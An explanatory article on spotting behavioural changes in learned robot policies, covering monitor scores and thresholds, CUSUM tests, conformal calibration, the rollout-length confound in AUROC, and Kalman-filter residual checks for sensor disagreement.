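# Early signs that a robot's behaviour has changed: model confidence, performance drift, sensor disagreement and operation outside limits

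## What a change in a robot's behaviour is and where it can be observed

Embodied AI is artificial intelligence that acts through a physical body, such as an arm bolted to a bench, a wheeled cart, a ship or a humanoid. A program takes in readings from cameras and other sensors and chooses a movement, and motors carry it out. Engineers used to program an industrial robot's movements in advance, and the robot repeated them. In a growing number of robots, a model trained on examples chooses the movements each time, which lets an arm grasp a part that lies crooked on the belt. But nobody has written down exactly what such a robot will do, and its behaviour can change without anyone deciding that it should.

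A *behavioural deviation* is a lasting change in what a robot does, compared with how it behaved when people tested and accepted it. A small change in conditions can cause one. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026), a survey of 89 works on learned robot control, describes a simulated test of two well-known models that had completed over 90% of the standard tasks. When the testers moved the objects slightly from their training positions, a change that a person would hardly notice, both models dropped to 0%. In another test, a changed camera angle or starting pose cut success from about 95% to under 30%. A newer model did better, scoring 38% on one group of tasks after the objects were moved. These results are from simulation, so they are weak evidence of how a robot would perform in any particular factory.

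### The policy and its output

A robot's *policy* is the learned model that turns sensor readings, and often an instruction, into actions. A *vision-language-action model* (VLA) is a policy that takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the cracked housings in the left tray", and outputs robot actions. Developers usually start with a model that was trained on pictures and text from the web and can already answer questions about images. They then train it further on recordings of robots at work, many of which were made while a person steered the robot by remote control.

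The policy is usually written as a probability distribution, $\pi(A_t \mid o_t)$. The observation $o_t$ contains the camera images at time $t$, the instruction, the robot's joint angles and how far its gripper is open. The output $A_t = (a_t, \dots, a_{t+H-1})$ is an *action chunk*, a short sequence of $H$ future actions. The robot carries out only the first $h$ actions before the policy generates a new chunk from a new observation. *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?* (2026) calls $h$ the execution horizon.

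Chunks let a policy control a robot that needs commands faster than the policy can run. OpenVLA, an open model with seven billion parameters, produces about six outputs a second on one high-end graphics card, while a robot often needs tens or hundreds of commands a second. With chunks, however, the robot acts for a moment on an old image, and any signal computed from the policy's output updates only when the policy plans again.

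Because $\pi$ is a distribution, one unusual movement is weak evidence of a deviation. Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) point out in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* that a policy can produce very different actions from the same observation and succeed with all of them, for instance by passing an obstacle on the left or on the right. The natural unit of comparison is the *rollout*, one attempt at a task from start to success, failure or timeout. It usually takes several rollouts to tell a change in the robot's behaviour from ordinary variation.

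### An inspection arm

Suppose a factory has an arm that inspects and sorts metal housings. A camera hangs above the belt. The arm lifts each housing, turns it in front of the camera, and sets it in the left tray if it is cracked and in the right tray if it is sound. Position sensors report the angle of every joint. A VLA runs the arm, and the engineers who accepted it kept the recordings of their test rollouts. Some months later the arm may behave differently for any of four reasons:

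- the camera's lens hazes over;
- a new type of part arrives on the belt;
- someone tampers with a position sensor;
- a software update goes wrong.

The arm is invented, but its problems are similar to those described in the literature. *Understanding and controlling deviations from required behaviour* (Gadd), which gives guidance on autonomous vehicles, lists lens flare, material stuck to the lens and scenes that the training data did not cover among the causes of deviation. *Out of Distribution Detection in Self-Adaptive Robots with AI-Powered Digital Twins* (Isaku, Sartaj and colleagues, 2025) lists sensor faults, drift in the motors and changes in the surroundings. Software engineers had classified tampering and bad updates long before the first VLA was trained.

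### One control cycle

The arm's work on a single housing consists of many passes around the same loop, and a different signal is available at each stage.

The loop starts at the sensors. A program can calculate the gripper's position from the angles measured by the joint sensors and the known lengths of the arm's segments. The camera image gives a separate estimate of the same position. The difference between the two is a *residual*, and it stays small as long as both sensors work and the engineers have aligned them properly. Sensor disagreement can be observed at this point, before the policy processes the data.

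The next place to observe a change is perception, where a part of the policy called the encoder compresses the image into a list of numbers, its *embedding*. Similar scenes tend to have embeddings that lie close together, so a monitor can compare the new embedding with those from accepted rollouts to measure how unfamiliar the input is. Input unlike the data on which the model was trained or the monitor calibrated is called *out-of-distribution* (OOD). Römer and colleagues measure unfamiliarity from the embedding rather than the raw image because the policy generates its actions from the embedding, and a difference that the encoder discards cannot alter the movement through the embedding.

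The policy then produces a chunk, and two signals become available at once. The first is confidence in the chosen action, which a program can estimate by drawing many chunks from the same observation. Confidence is high if the chunks cluster around one or two clear plans and low if they scatter. The second is the stability of the plans over time. Each chunk reaches $H$ steps ahead and the robot carries out $h$ of them, so two successive chunks overlap for $H-h$ steps. If each chunk has 16 actions and the arm carries out eight, the old and new plans overlap for eight steps. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) compares the plans over this overlap, because a policy may reasonably plan to go right or left of an obstacle but should not keep switching.

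Unfamiliar input does not always lower a model's confidence. Isaku and colleagues ran a forecasting model alongside an office robot and sorted its predictions by how familiar the input was and how confident the model was. About 51% were unfamiliar and confident, and about 49% were familiar and confident, so almost none were uncertain. The researchers suspected that the model was overconfident. It predicted the robot's path and did not steer the robot, but a steering policy can also stay confident when its input is far from its training data.

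After the policy, a conventional controller turns the planned positions into motor commands, and the robot moves. Its speed, force, reach and load are now physical quantities that can each have a written limit, as can the lighting over the belt. The *operational design domain* (ODD) is the document that sets out such conditions. The signal here is how close a measured value is to its limit.

The final stage is the result, which is that the housing lies in either the right tray or the wrong one. A single result is almost no evidence of whether the arm has changed, but the success rate over weeks can be good evidence, provided that somebody checks the trays. Results can also reveal problems that the earlier stages can miss. Agia notes that a policy may confidently put an object in the wrong place while its plans remain steady throughout.

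The stages affect one another in a loop. Each movement changes the next image, so a small error can feed back through the stages and grow. Agia attributes such failures to several linked errors along a rollout, which no single reading captures. In *ReAP*, Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026) combine a detector for the current image with a system that forecasts how a proposed action will change the scene and estimates the risk of failure from that forecast.

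The choice of signals also depends on access to the policy. Embeddings and repeated samples require that access, and a factory that rents a model running on someone else's server may not have it. *RoboMonitor* (2026) describes a monitor for this situation. It is trained on recorded robot states and actions, but on the working robot it uses only the instruction and the camera images.

### Fault, deviation, failure and attack

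People often use four words interchangeably, although they mean different things. A *fault* is a broken part, such as a bearing, a cable or a piece of software. A *deviation* is a change in behaviour. A *failure* means that the robot cannot complete its task. An *attack* means that someone caused the change on purpose.

The standard vocabulary of dependable computing, set out in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004), is slightly different. It defines a fault as the judged or supposed cause of an error, an error as the part of a system's state that may lead to a failure, and a failure as a departure from correct service. Faults in this sense include operators' mistakes, incorrect installations of new software and deliberate intrusions, as well as worn parts. The narrower meaning, a broken part, is more convenient for a robot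 because it separates what is broken from who caused it.

Their observation that a fault can lie dormant, and that many errors never reach the outside of the system, applies under either meaning. If a cable cracks in a joint that the arm barely uses, the arm has a fault but sorts exactly as before. Conversely, the arm may handle a new type of part clumsily even though nothing in the arm is broken.

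A robot fails when it does not accomplish its task, and it deviates, as defined above, when its behaviour differs from its own accepted past behaviour. Gadd uses "deviation" to mean a departure from *required* behaviour, which is motion that is safe, efficient, understandable and possible to guarantee. Gadd's sense is closer to what an owner cares about, but it is harder to measure from moment to moment. A program would need to know what the right movement was, whereas the accepted past behaviour is already recorded.

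If the arm begins to put every housing down and grip it again, taking nine seconds instead of six, its behaviour has deviated, but it has not failed as long as every housing still ends up in the right tray. Failures can also occur without deviation. If the engineers accepted the arm knowing that it misplaced two housings in a hundred, and it still misplaces two in a hundred a year later, each misplaced housing is a failure, but the arm's behaviour has not changed.

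Agia's experiments give a rough measure of how common such cases are. In one simulated task, a policy controlled two mobile robots closing a box. With boxes like those in the training data, it succeeded in 91% of rollouts and failed in the other 9% with no change in conditions. With boxes of other sizes, it still succeeded in 41% of rollouts, although it had not been trained for them. Agia also tried three monitors that scored only how much new images differed from the accepted ones. All three raised an alarm in every one of those successful rollouts, so they correctly detected the changed conditions but were useless there for predicting failure.

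The difference matters when reading this research because much of it evaluates monitors on failures. Römer and colleagues, Agia, and Liu and colleagues all judge their systems by how well and how early they detect rollouts that fail. A high score on that test is useful, but it does not show that the monitor would react to an arm that has become slow but still succeeds.

An attack differs from the rest by intent, which sensors can't measure. Avižienis and colleagues give the example of someone heating a computer's memory with a hairdryer to cause errors that let an intruder past its security. A failed cooling fan might heat the same memory and produce similar readings, so a monitor can show that something changed but often can't show whether anyone intended it. Some attacks also don't affect the robot's movements. An intruder can do harm by copying the factory's camera recordings without changing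 how the arm sorts.

### Score, threshold and alarm

A *monitor* is a program that computes a score from a running robot's data and raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. For the inspection arm, the score might be the distance between the two estimates of the gripper's position. If that distance stayed below four millimetres through all the accepted rollouts, the engineers might set the threshold at five.

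Published monitors mostly refine these two choices. Isaku and colleagues take the mean of the score in normal running and add a multiple of its standard deviation, for example three. Agia adds up the scores from the start of the rollout and sets the threshold at a high quantile of the totals from successful rollouts:

$$\eta_t = \sum_{i \le t} s_i, \qquad \text{alarm if } \eta_t > \gamma.$$

Here $s_i$ is the score at step $i$, and $\gamma$ is the value that 95% of the successful rollouts stayed below. A running total detects slight jitter that never stops, which a threshold on each separate step could miss. Römer and colleagues add up only the most recent scores, so a brief disturbance eventually stops affecting the total. They also vary the threshold during the rollout, because their scores are often lowest at the start. They raise an alarm only when the scores for unfamiliar input and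 uncertain actions both exceed their thresholds.

Agia calibrated with 50 successful rollouts for each simulated task and ten for the real robot. With only ten totals, the 95% point depends almost entirely on the highest one or two, so a single odd rollout can move the threshold a long way. Neither Agia nor Römer and colleagues need examples of failure, which are expensive and sometimes dangerous to collect, whereas Liu and colleagues train their detector on both failed and successful rollouts.

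A monitor whose threshold is set using only successful rollouts detects deviation from accepted behaviour, even when its makers present it as a predictor of failure. Some of the alarms they count as false will therefore be responses to real changes that did no harm. Moving the threshold cannot remove this ambiguity; a lower threshold raises the alarm sooner but also produces more false alarms.

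## How early detection is measured

Suppose somebody knocks the inspection arm's camera out of line at exactly ten o'clock. The two estimates of the gripper's position begin to disagree, the monitor raises an alarm four seconds later, and six seconds after that the arm drops a housing beside the tray. The knock is the *onset*, the moment at which the behaviour, or its cause, actually changed. The *detection delay* is the time from onset to alarm, and the *lead time* is the time from the alarm to the failure it warns of:

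$$\text{delay} = t_{\text{alarm}} - t_{\text{onset}}, \qquad \text{lead time} = t_{\text{failure}} - t_{\text{alarm}}.$$

Here the delay from the knock to the alarm is four seconds, and the lead time from the alarm to the drop is six. Together they make up the ten seconds between the knock and the drop, so shortening the delay leaves that much more time to stop the arm. Six seconds is plenty if the drop was still avoidable when the alarm came.

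### Deciding when the change began

Most deviations have no obvious onset, so researchers have to set one by a rule, and the detection delay they report depends on that rule. A knock to the robot has a clear start, but a lens can take weeks to haze over, and a missed grasp may have gone wrong when the gripper closed or a second earlier, when the policy selected an approach.

*Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) divides a task into phases, such as "bowl grasped". It sets the onset of failure in a rollout at the last time the robot drops the object or the step by which a fixed share of successful rollouts had reached a phase that this one never reaches, whichever is earlier. If most successful rollouts have grasped the bowl by step 60 and the robot never grasps it, the onset is step 60, even if the policy made its mistake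 at step 40. With this rule, the median delay of the paper's monitor on one simulated VLA was 10 steps, while a comparison monitor's was 25.

Kang and Seo (2026), in *CUSP*, relied on human judgement to set the onset of each event. Their wheeled robot drove off-road while a person stood ready to take over. Three annotators later watched the video and marked the first frame at which continuing along the path would lead into a hazard. The median of their times became the onset. Because the person's takeover prevented the failure, Kang and Seo measured lead time up to the takeover. Their monitor caught 85 of 142 such events with a median delay of 3.7 seconds, and 64 of its alarms came more than two seconds before the person acted.

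The annotators knew a takeover was coming, so they may have marked the onset earlier than a driver would have noticed it. The rule also counts an alarm one second before the marked onset as false, although a driver might welcome it.

A median delay covers only the events that a monitor detects, so a monitor that misses most events can still look fast. One of Kang and Seo's comparison methods had a median delay of 2.0 seconds but caught only three of 142 events. They therefore also report the share of *all* events caught within three seconds of onset, which was 22% for their monitor and 1.4% for the method with the shorter median delay.

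### The price of an earlier alarm

The simplest monitor compares each reading with a fixed threshold. Suppose normal readings follow a bell curve and the monitor raises an alarm whenever a reading is more than three standard deviations above or below the mean. A normal reading has a 0.27% chance of triggering the alarm, so a false alarm occurs about once every 370 readings, according to SigmaXL's *Average Run Length (ARL)*. If the mean then shifts by one standard deviation, each reading has a 2.3% chance of triggering the alarm, and the monitor takes about 44 readings on average to detect the shift.

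Lowering the threshold to two standard deviations would cut the average delay from 44 readings to about six, but false alarms would come every 22 readings instead of every 370. No setting of this threshold gives both a short delay and rare false alarms, because a single reading from the shifted distribution looks much like a normal one.

Early detection can be measured by the *average run length*, the expected number of readings before an alarm. It should be long while nothing has changed and short after a change. *Multi-rank Subspace Change-point Detection with Application in Monitoring Robotic Swarms* (2025) uses $\mathbb{E}_\infty[T]$ and $\mathbb{E}_0[T]$ for these two cases, where $T$ is the time of the alarm. The subscript is the time of the change, with $\infty$ meaning that it never happens and $0$ that it happens at the start.

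### The cumulative-sum test

One slightly high reading means nothing, but twenty in a row probably mean something. The statistician E. S. Page turned this into a test in *Continuous Inspection Schemes* (1954). The *cumulative-sum test*, or CUSUM, adds up small excesses over time:

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + x_t - k), \qquad S_0 = 0, \qquad \text{alarm if } S_t > h.$$

Here $x_t$ is the reading at step $t$, measured in standard deviations from its normal mean, $k$ is an allowance that the test subtracts at each step, and $h$ is the threshold. With $k = 0.5$, the readings 1.2, −0.3, 1.9, 0.8 and 1.4 give sums of 0.7, 0, 1.4, 1.7 and 2.6. In normal running the readings average zero, so the sum tends to fall by 0.5 per step and keeps returning to zero. After an upward shift of one standard deviation, it tends to rise by 0.5 per step.

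The test would not work without the zero in the formula, which keeps the sum from going negative. *Autonomous Hamiltonian certification and changepoint detection* (2026) points out that without this limit, the expected time to a false alarm can be infinite, but so can the delay in detecting a change that comes late. After an hour of normal running at 50 readings a second, the sum would stand near −90,000, and the shifted readings would need another hour to bring it back to zero.

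The allowance also distinguishes CUSUM from Agia's running total, which restarts with each rollout. CUSUM can run continuously for weeks.

The usual choice of $k$ is half the shift that the engineers want to detect. To see why, compare how probable a reading $x$ is after a shift of $\delta$ standard deviations with how probable it is in normal running. For bell curves of equal width, the logarithm of that ratio is

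$$\ln \frac{p_1(x)}{p_0(x)} = \delta x - \frac{\delta^2}{2} = \delta\left(x - \frac{\delta}{2}\right).$$

So adding up $x - \delta/2$ is the same as adding up the evidence for a shift, apart from the constant factor $\delta$. Bourazas (2026) notes in *Statistical Process Control* that a small $k$ suits small shifts but makes the test slow to react to large ones.

A common textbook setting is $k = 0.5$ and $h = 5$. The table compares it with the three-standard-deviation test.

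| Shift in the mean (standard deviations) | Readings to an alarm, three-sigma test | Readings to an alarm, CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (false alarm) | 370 | 465 |
| 0.25 | 281 | 139 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 |
| 1 | 44 | 10 |

CUSUM detects a shift of one standard deviation about four times as fast, and its false alarms are rarer. The average of 465 readings between false alarms in *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* is for a chart that runs two sums, one for upward shifts and one for downward shifts. One sum is enough for a score where only a rise matters, such as the distance between two position estimates, and the average then doubles to about 930 readings.

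### Why a higher threshold costs little

A gap of 465 readings between false alarms is acceptable in a factory laboratory that measures one sample an hour. A robot that takes 50 readings a second would have a false alarm about every nine seconds, so it needs a much higher $h$. Raising $h$ adds only a small delay to detection.

The relation follows from the average evidence in one reading. The *Kullback–Leibler divergence* $D$ between the changed and the normal distribution is the average of $\ln(p_1(x)/p_0(x))$ over readings taken after the change. It is large when the two distributions are easy to tell apart and zero when they are identical. After the change, the summed evidence rises by $D$ per reading on average. The threshold that it must reach is roughly the logarithm of the wanted gap between false alarms, which is how *A Quantum Speedup in Localizing Transmission Loss Change in Optical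 Networks* (2025) sets it, with an addition for the number of links it watches. Dividing the height by the speed gives

$$\text{delay} \approx \frac{\ln(\text{samples between false alarms})}{D}.$$

For a shift of $\delta$ standard deviations, $D = \delta^2/2$, so a shift of one standard deviation gives $D = 0.5$. With the textbook gap of 465 readings between false alarms, the formula gives a delay of $\ln(465)/D = 6.14/0.5$, or about 12 readings. The exact delay is about 10, so the formula is only a rough guide when the gap is this short.

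Suppose the factory will tolerate one false alarm every eight hours, which is one in 1.44 million readings. With $k = 0.5$, each extra unit of $h$ makes false alarms about 2.7 times rarer and adds about two readings to the delay. Raising $h$ from 5 to 13 meets this limit but increases the delay from 10 readings to about 26, or roughly half a second. A better signal helps more than a lower threshold, because doubling the size of the shift relative to the noise cuts the delay to a quarter.

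Lorden showed in *Procedures for Reacting to a Change in Distribution* (1971) that, as the required gap between false alarms grows, no test with the same gap has a substantially shorter worst-case detection delay than CUSUM. In the worst case, the change comes at the worst possible moment, after the least favourable readings, for instance when CUSUM's running sum has just returned to zero.

These results assume that the readings are independent and that both distributions are known in advance. Robot data usually violates both assumptions. Readings taken a fiftieth of a second apart tend to be similar, so one harmless vibration can raise many in a row, and false alarms may come far sooner than the table indicates. The score from a learned monitor may not follow a bell curve either.

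Kang and Seo applied CUSUM to a monitor that uses camera images to estimate, twice a second, how likely a hazard is within the next four seconds. The CUSUM adds up the standardised estimates, with an allowance of $k = 3$. They set the alarm threshold $h$ separately at each of five test sites from the first two minutes of normal driving, aiming for at most ten false alarms an hour. They did not rely on CUSUM theory because the textbook tables would have been wrong here: about 97% of normal frames fell below the allowance, compared with the 99.9% expected from a bell curve.

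With the same scores and the same false-alarm target, CUSUM detected 85 of the 142 events, a threshold on single frames detected 53, and a sum over a short sliding window detected 26. The 95% interval for CUSUM's advantage over the single-frame threshold was 22 to 43 events. CUSUM's actual false-alarm rates ranged from 7.3 to 12.9 an hour, which is respectable for a threshold based on 240 frames. The highest rate is weak evidence, though, because it comes from two false alarms in nine minutes of driving.

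### Calibrating thresholds on successful rollouts

When the distribution of a score is unknown, engineers can take the threshold from recorded rollouts. *Conformal calibration* is a way of doing this that comes with a guarantee. In its simplest form, the engineers

1. run the accepted policy until they have $n$ successful rollouts;
2. record the highest score that each rollout reached;
3. sort these $n$ values from lowest to highest;
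4. set the threshold at value number $\lceil (n+1)(1-\delta) \rceil$, where $\delta$ is the false-alarm rate that they will accept.

If a new successful rollout comes from the same conditions as the recorded ones, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the $n+1$ ranks among theirs. The chance that it exceeds the threshold is therefore at most $\delta$, whatever the distribution of scores. With 50 rollouts and $\delta = 0.1$, the threshold is the 46th-lowest score. Ten rollouts are too few for $\delta = 0.05$, because the threshold would have to be the 11th-lowest of ten scores. A 5% guarantee requires at least 19 successful rollouts.

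*ActProbe* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) calibrates this way, with one constant threshold for the whole rollout and a default $\delta$ of 0.15. A constant threshold must be above the highest normal peak, so it can be higher than necessary at the start of a rollout. Römer and colleagues set their time-varying threshold by splitting the successful rollouts into two groups. They use one group to calculate the average score at each step and the other to calculate the width of a band around that average. The band is wide enough for the chosen share of rollouts to stay inside it from start to finish, so the same guarantee applies.

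They also tried a simpler threshold, which takes the quantile of the scores at each step separately. It has no such guarantee, because every step of a rollout is another chance for a false alarm. Averaged over five tasks and over values of $\delta$ from 0.01 to 0.1, it caught 91% of failures, on average after 30% of the time allowed, but raised an alarm in 35% of successful rollouts. The band caught 72% of failures, on average after 47% of the time allowed, and raised an alarm in 16% of successful rollouts. That 16% is above the nominal rate, but the tests included successful rollouts with altered objects and positions, which the guarantee does not cover.

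The unit of the false-alarm rate matters too, because a low rate per rollout can mean many false alarms per hour. An arm that sorts a housing every six seconds completes 600 rollouts an hour, so a rate of 5% per rollout would produce 30 false alarms an hour.

The guarantee limits false alarms but does not ensure that the monitor will catch failures. Römer and colleagues acknowledge this about their own method and say they would need examples of failure to guarantee a limit on missed failures. A monitor that produced random numbers could be calibrated the same way and would meet the same false-alarm limit.

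The guarantee also fails when conditions change. *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving a vision-language-action model the same instruction in four wordings and using the disagreement between the resulting action chunks as a score. Wording was expected to matter because, in simulation, rewording the instruction cut OpenVLA's success rate from 85.6% to 47.6%. The threshold was calibrated on one set of tabletop tasks so that 10% of planning steps would exceed it, but on another set 39% did. The disagreement was normally about twice as high on the new tasks, although nothing was wrong with the robot.

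A monitor's calibration can also become unreliable when its score controls the robot. In a further test, Li and colleagues calibrated on the same set of tasks and had the robot replan sooner whenever disagreement was high. With a nominal rate of 10%, the share of planning steps above the threshold was 15.6% on ordinary rollouts and 33.3% on the controlled ones. Because the robot planned more often in doubtful situations, more of the readings came from those situations. An inspection arm that slowed down whenever its score rose could have the same problem.

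### Measures for whole rollouts

Most research on robot policies starts from a set of finished rollouts, each labelled as a success or a failure. Agia counts a failure as detected if the monitor raises an alarm at any step of the failed rollout, and takes the time of the first alarm as the detection time. Römer and colleagues divide this time by the longest time allowed, $T$, to get the *normalised detection time* (DT). A DT of 0.3 means the alarm came after 30% of the time allowed.

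DT is misleading by itself, since a monitor that raises an alarm at the first step of every rollout gets a perfect zero. Accuracy has the opposite weakness, because a monitor can wait for the timeout and then correctly announce that the robot has failed. Römer and colleagues therefore propose *timestep-wise accuracy* (TWA), in which a correct alarm earns $1 - \text{DT}$ instead of a full point:

$$\text{TWA} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{N_{\text{fail}}} \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{detected}} (1 - \text{DT}_i) \;+\; \text{share of successes without an alarm}\right).$$

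A monitor that always raises an alarm immediately scores 0.5, as does one that waits for the timeout or one that never raises an alarm. The best average in the tests was 0.65, which is better than it looks next to a perfect score of 1 but not far above the score for never raising an alarm.

Neither DT nor TWA uses the onset. If a robot first goes wrong after 80% of the allowed time, an alarm at 20% still scores well, even though the robot had not yet gone wrong. The monitor may have picked up a real warning sign, or it may have been right by chance. Ahmed and colleagues therefore counted the alarms that came before the onset. These made up 29 to 38% of their comparison monitor's alarms on two groups of simulated tasks, and 7 to 21% of the alarms from one version of their own monitor across the groups they tested.

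Another approach is to test, without setting a threshold, whether early scores separate failures from successes. Huang and colleagues take the highest score in the first quarter of each rollout and calculate the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen failure scores higher than a randomly chosen success. Their detector averaged 0.758 over nine test settings. However, longer rollouts have longer first quarters. The first quarter is seven steps for a failure that runs for 28 planning steps but about three for a success that takes 13, and the highest of seven scores tends to exceed the highest of three.

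### The length confound

In most simulated tests, a rollout ends as soon as the robot succeeds, and a failed rollout runs until the timeout, so failures are longer than successes almost by definition. In the tests by Li and colleagues, successes took a median of 13 planning steps and failures took 28. Counting the steps gave an AUROC of 1.000, the score of a perfect monitor, without using any information about what the robot was doing.

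A score also has this advantage if it is a total or maximum over the whole rollout. Li and colleagues compared four signals on 500 rollouts, first over each rollout's full length and then over the first five planning steps, which every rollout reached.

| Signal | AUROC, whole rollout | AUROC, first five steps |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement between rewordings of the instruction | 0.836 | 0.480 |
| Disagreement after small changes to the image | 0.959 | 0.444 |
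| Disagreement after adding noise inside the model | 1.000 | 0.539 |
| Disagreement between successive plans | 1.000 | 0.629 |

Over five steps, no signal was clearly better than chance. But only 14 of the 500 rollouts failed, so this test could easily have missed a weak effect.

The same problem appeared in a study of training data. *What Demonstration Curation Metrics Do to Your Policy* (2026) tested methods for separating defective recordings of a robot task from good ones, and several reached an AUROC of 1.000. When every recording was cut to 324 steps, the length of the shortest good one, the AUROC for path length fell to 0.500 and those for the other listed methods fell to between 0.440 and 0.761. The shortened recordings still contained evidence of the defsects, since the gripper had let go of the bowl by step 324 in 91% of the defective ones.

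Römer and colleagues concluded that one monitor, which adds up scores from the start of the rollout, recognised failures mainly by their length. It did much better on tasks where failures lasted far longer than successes, and it detected the failures late.

Cutting every rollout to the same short opening removes the confound but also leaves out any failure that develops later. Ahmed and colleagues had this problem with a task in which two arms lift a pot. Most failures happened after the arms had grasped the pot, later than the frames the researchers scored, and the AUROC was no higher than 0.60.

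To test later warnings fairly, Li and colleagues borrowed the *risk set* from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies the time until an event. At each planning step $t$, they compare only the rollouts that are still running, using only the scores up to that step. These rollouts have all lasted equally long, so length can't separate them. Repeating the comparison at every step gives a curve of AUROC over time instead of a single number.

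A harder test set had 500 rollouts with an extra mug on the table, of which 51 failed. Disagreement between rewordings was the only signal better than chance over the first seven planning steps, but it was weak, with an AUROC of about 0.60 to 0.62. The other signals became informative from about the eighth step. Two of them had overtaken it by the twelfth, with AUROCs of 0.70 to 0.79, but by then there was little time left to act.

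The method has its own bias because quick successes drop out of the comparison, so the later figures are based on 85 to 175 rollouts in which the successes are unusually slow. The early result is also tentative because Li and colleagues compared four signals at seven steps without correcting for the number of comparisons.

An unusually long rollout is still a legitimate warning sign on a working robot. If the inspection arm normally takes six seconds per housing and has spent twelve on one, something is probably wrong, and a timer that detects this needs almost no resources. But the timer can't raise an alarm until the rollout has already run long, so it is a useful minimum standard for any other monitor. Ahmed and colleagues tested a timer that raised an alarm once a rollout had outlasted 95% of the successful ones. The alarm came 49 to 158 steps after the onset, compared with 10 to 28 steps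 for their monitor.

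## Disagreement between sensors

Comparing sensor readings can give a much earlier alarm than timing a rollout. A program can check a reading against a second sensor that measures the same quantity, a physical model of how the robot should have moved, or a different kind of sensor that observes the same scene.

The simplest check compares two sensors that measure the same quantity. The drone in *LIVE-RIS* (2026) carries three inertial measurement units, which measure acceleration and rotation. If one registers a turn and the other two do not, at least one unit is faulty.

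A sensor's readings can also be checked against a physical model instead of a second sensor. In a survey of attack detection for autonomous vehicles, Akowuah and Kong define a *physical invariant* as a property that a physical system always has, because its state changes according to physical laws. For example, a car can't move sideways. Gadd describes a way to estimate a car's motion from radar that uses this fact to discard bad matches between successive scans.

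*Energy-Based Fault Detection and Isolation Framework for Flat Port-Hamiltonian Mechanical Systems* (2026) includes a test that applies the same idea to a six-joint arm. The test calculates the torque, or turning force, that each joint should need and subtracts it from the torque the controller commanded. This gives one residual per joint, so a large value also suggests where the problem is. The paper compares this test with a method based on the arm's kinetic energy, which gives only one residual for the whole arm. A large residual does not always mean a fault, though, because an unusually heavy housing requires extra torque, as a stiff joint does.

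A program can also check different kinds of sensors against each other. A camera and a *lidar*, which measures distances with laser light, should both detect a person standing in front of a cart. It is harder to say how much disagreement is normal in this case because the program compares objects rather than numbers.

### The residual test

For numerical readings, the usual tool is a *Kalman filter*, a program that keeps a running estimate of a robot's state, such as its position and speed, and of how uncertain that estimate is. The residual test has five steps, which *Progress-Based Fault Detection and Health-Aware Task Allocation for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) sets out in their standard form:

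1. **Predict.** From its last estimate and the robot's commands, the filter calculates the present state $\hat{x}_t^-$ and the covariance $P_t^-$ of the error in that prediction. For a single number, the covariance is the square of the standard deviation.
2. **Measure.** The sensor delivers a reading $y_t$, whose noise has covariance $R$.
3. **Subtract.** The matrix $C$ converts the predicted state into a predicted reading. The residual, also called the innovation, is $\tilde{y}_t = y_t - C\hat{x}_t^-$.
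4. **Scale.** The expected covariance of the residual combines both sources of error, $S_t = C P_t^- C^\top + R$. Dividing by it gives the *normalised innovation squared*, $d_t = \tilde{y}_t^\top S_t^{-1} \tilde{y}_t$.
5. **Compare.** The monitor raises an alarm if $d_t$ is above a threshold, called the gate.

Scaling matters because whether a residual is alarming depends on how uncertain the prediction is. A 10 cm residual may be normal after several seconds without a good reading, when the prediction is uncertain, but far too large just after a precise reading.

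The gate comes from the *chi-squared distribution*, which describes the sum of the squares of $m$ independent values from a standard bell curve. If the filter's model is right and the errors follow bell curves, $d_t$ has this distribution, with $m$ equal to the number of values in the reading. 99% of normal results then fall below 6.63 for a reading with one value, 9.21 for two values and 16.81 for six.

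Suppose a cart takes the sorted housings to a storeroom. A filter predicts its position from a ceiling camera with a standard deviation of 3 cm, and a laser scanner on the cart measures the position with a standard deviation of 4 cm. If the two errors are independent, their variances add up, so the difference between the two positions has a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{3^2 + 4^2} = 5 \text{ cm}.$$

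A gate at three standard deviations is therefore 15 cm, which corresponds to $d_t = 15^2/25 = 9$. If somebody knocks the scanner and its position jumps by 15 cm, the residual reaches the gate at once, plus or minus the noise. If the scanner instead drifts by 1 cm per second, the drift takes about 15 seconds to reach the gate. Noise usually pushes a reading over the gate sooner, after about 11 seconds on average with one reading a second.

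This calculation needs accurate covariances. If the engineers took the standard deviation of the difference to be 4 cm when it was really 5 cm, they would set the gate at 12 cm, and false alarms would be about six times as common. In *Schur-Neural KF* (2026), a filter with learned corrections came close to the theory on 1,500 test trajectories of a modelled wheeled robot: 95.4% of normal results fell below the 95% limit and 99.1% below the 99% limit. Accurate covariances are harder to obtain for real hardware. Kabaoglu and Sariel (2026), in *UAV-SEAD*, warn that sensor covariances change over time and depend on calibration, and that manufacturers often publish only average values, if they publish any.

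Engineers can set the gate from recorded data instead of calculating it from covariances. *GPS Spoofing Attack Detection in Autonomous Vehicles Using Adaptive DBSCAN* (2025) uses the largest difference recorded between a car's GPS and its in-vehicle sensors. Such a gate produces no false alarms on the recordings used to set it, but it would miss a lasting offset slightly smaller than the largest normal error.

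### When the filter follows the bad sensor

In the cart example, the ceiling camera keeps the prediction in the right place while the scanner drifts. Without the camera, the filter would base each prediction on the scanner's earlier readings, so the prediction would drift with the scanner.

After each reading, a Kalman filter corrects its estimate by a share of the residual. With the standard deviations above, that share is $9/25$, or 0.36. Suppose the cart stands still, the scanner drifts by 1 cm per second, and there is one reading a second. The residual $r$ grows only until the correction keeps up with the drift:

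$$0.36\, r = 1 \text{ cm}, \qquad r \approx 2.8 \text{ cm}.$$

From then on, the residual averages 2.8 cm, however far the scanner drifts. After a minute, the estimated position is wrong by nearly 60 cm, but the average residual is still only about half a standard deviation.

A filter that combines several sensors can produce a wrong estimate if it gives most weight to one that is wrong. Kabaoglu and Sariel note that the extended Kalman filter, which handles nonlinear motion and is used in many drones, can let incorrect data into its estimate. Shen, Won and colleagues (2020), in *Drift with Devil*, showed that false GPS signals could mislead multi-sensor localisation designed for self-driving cars.

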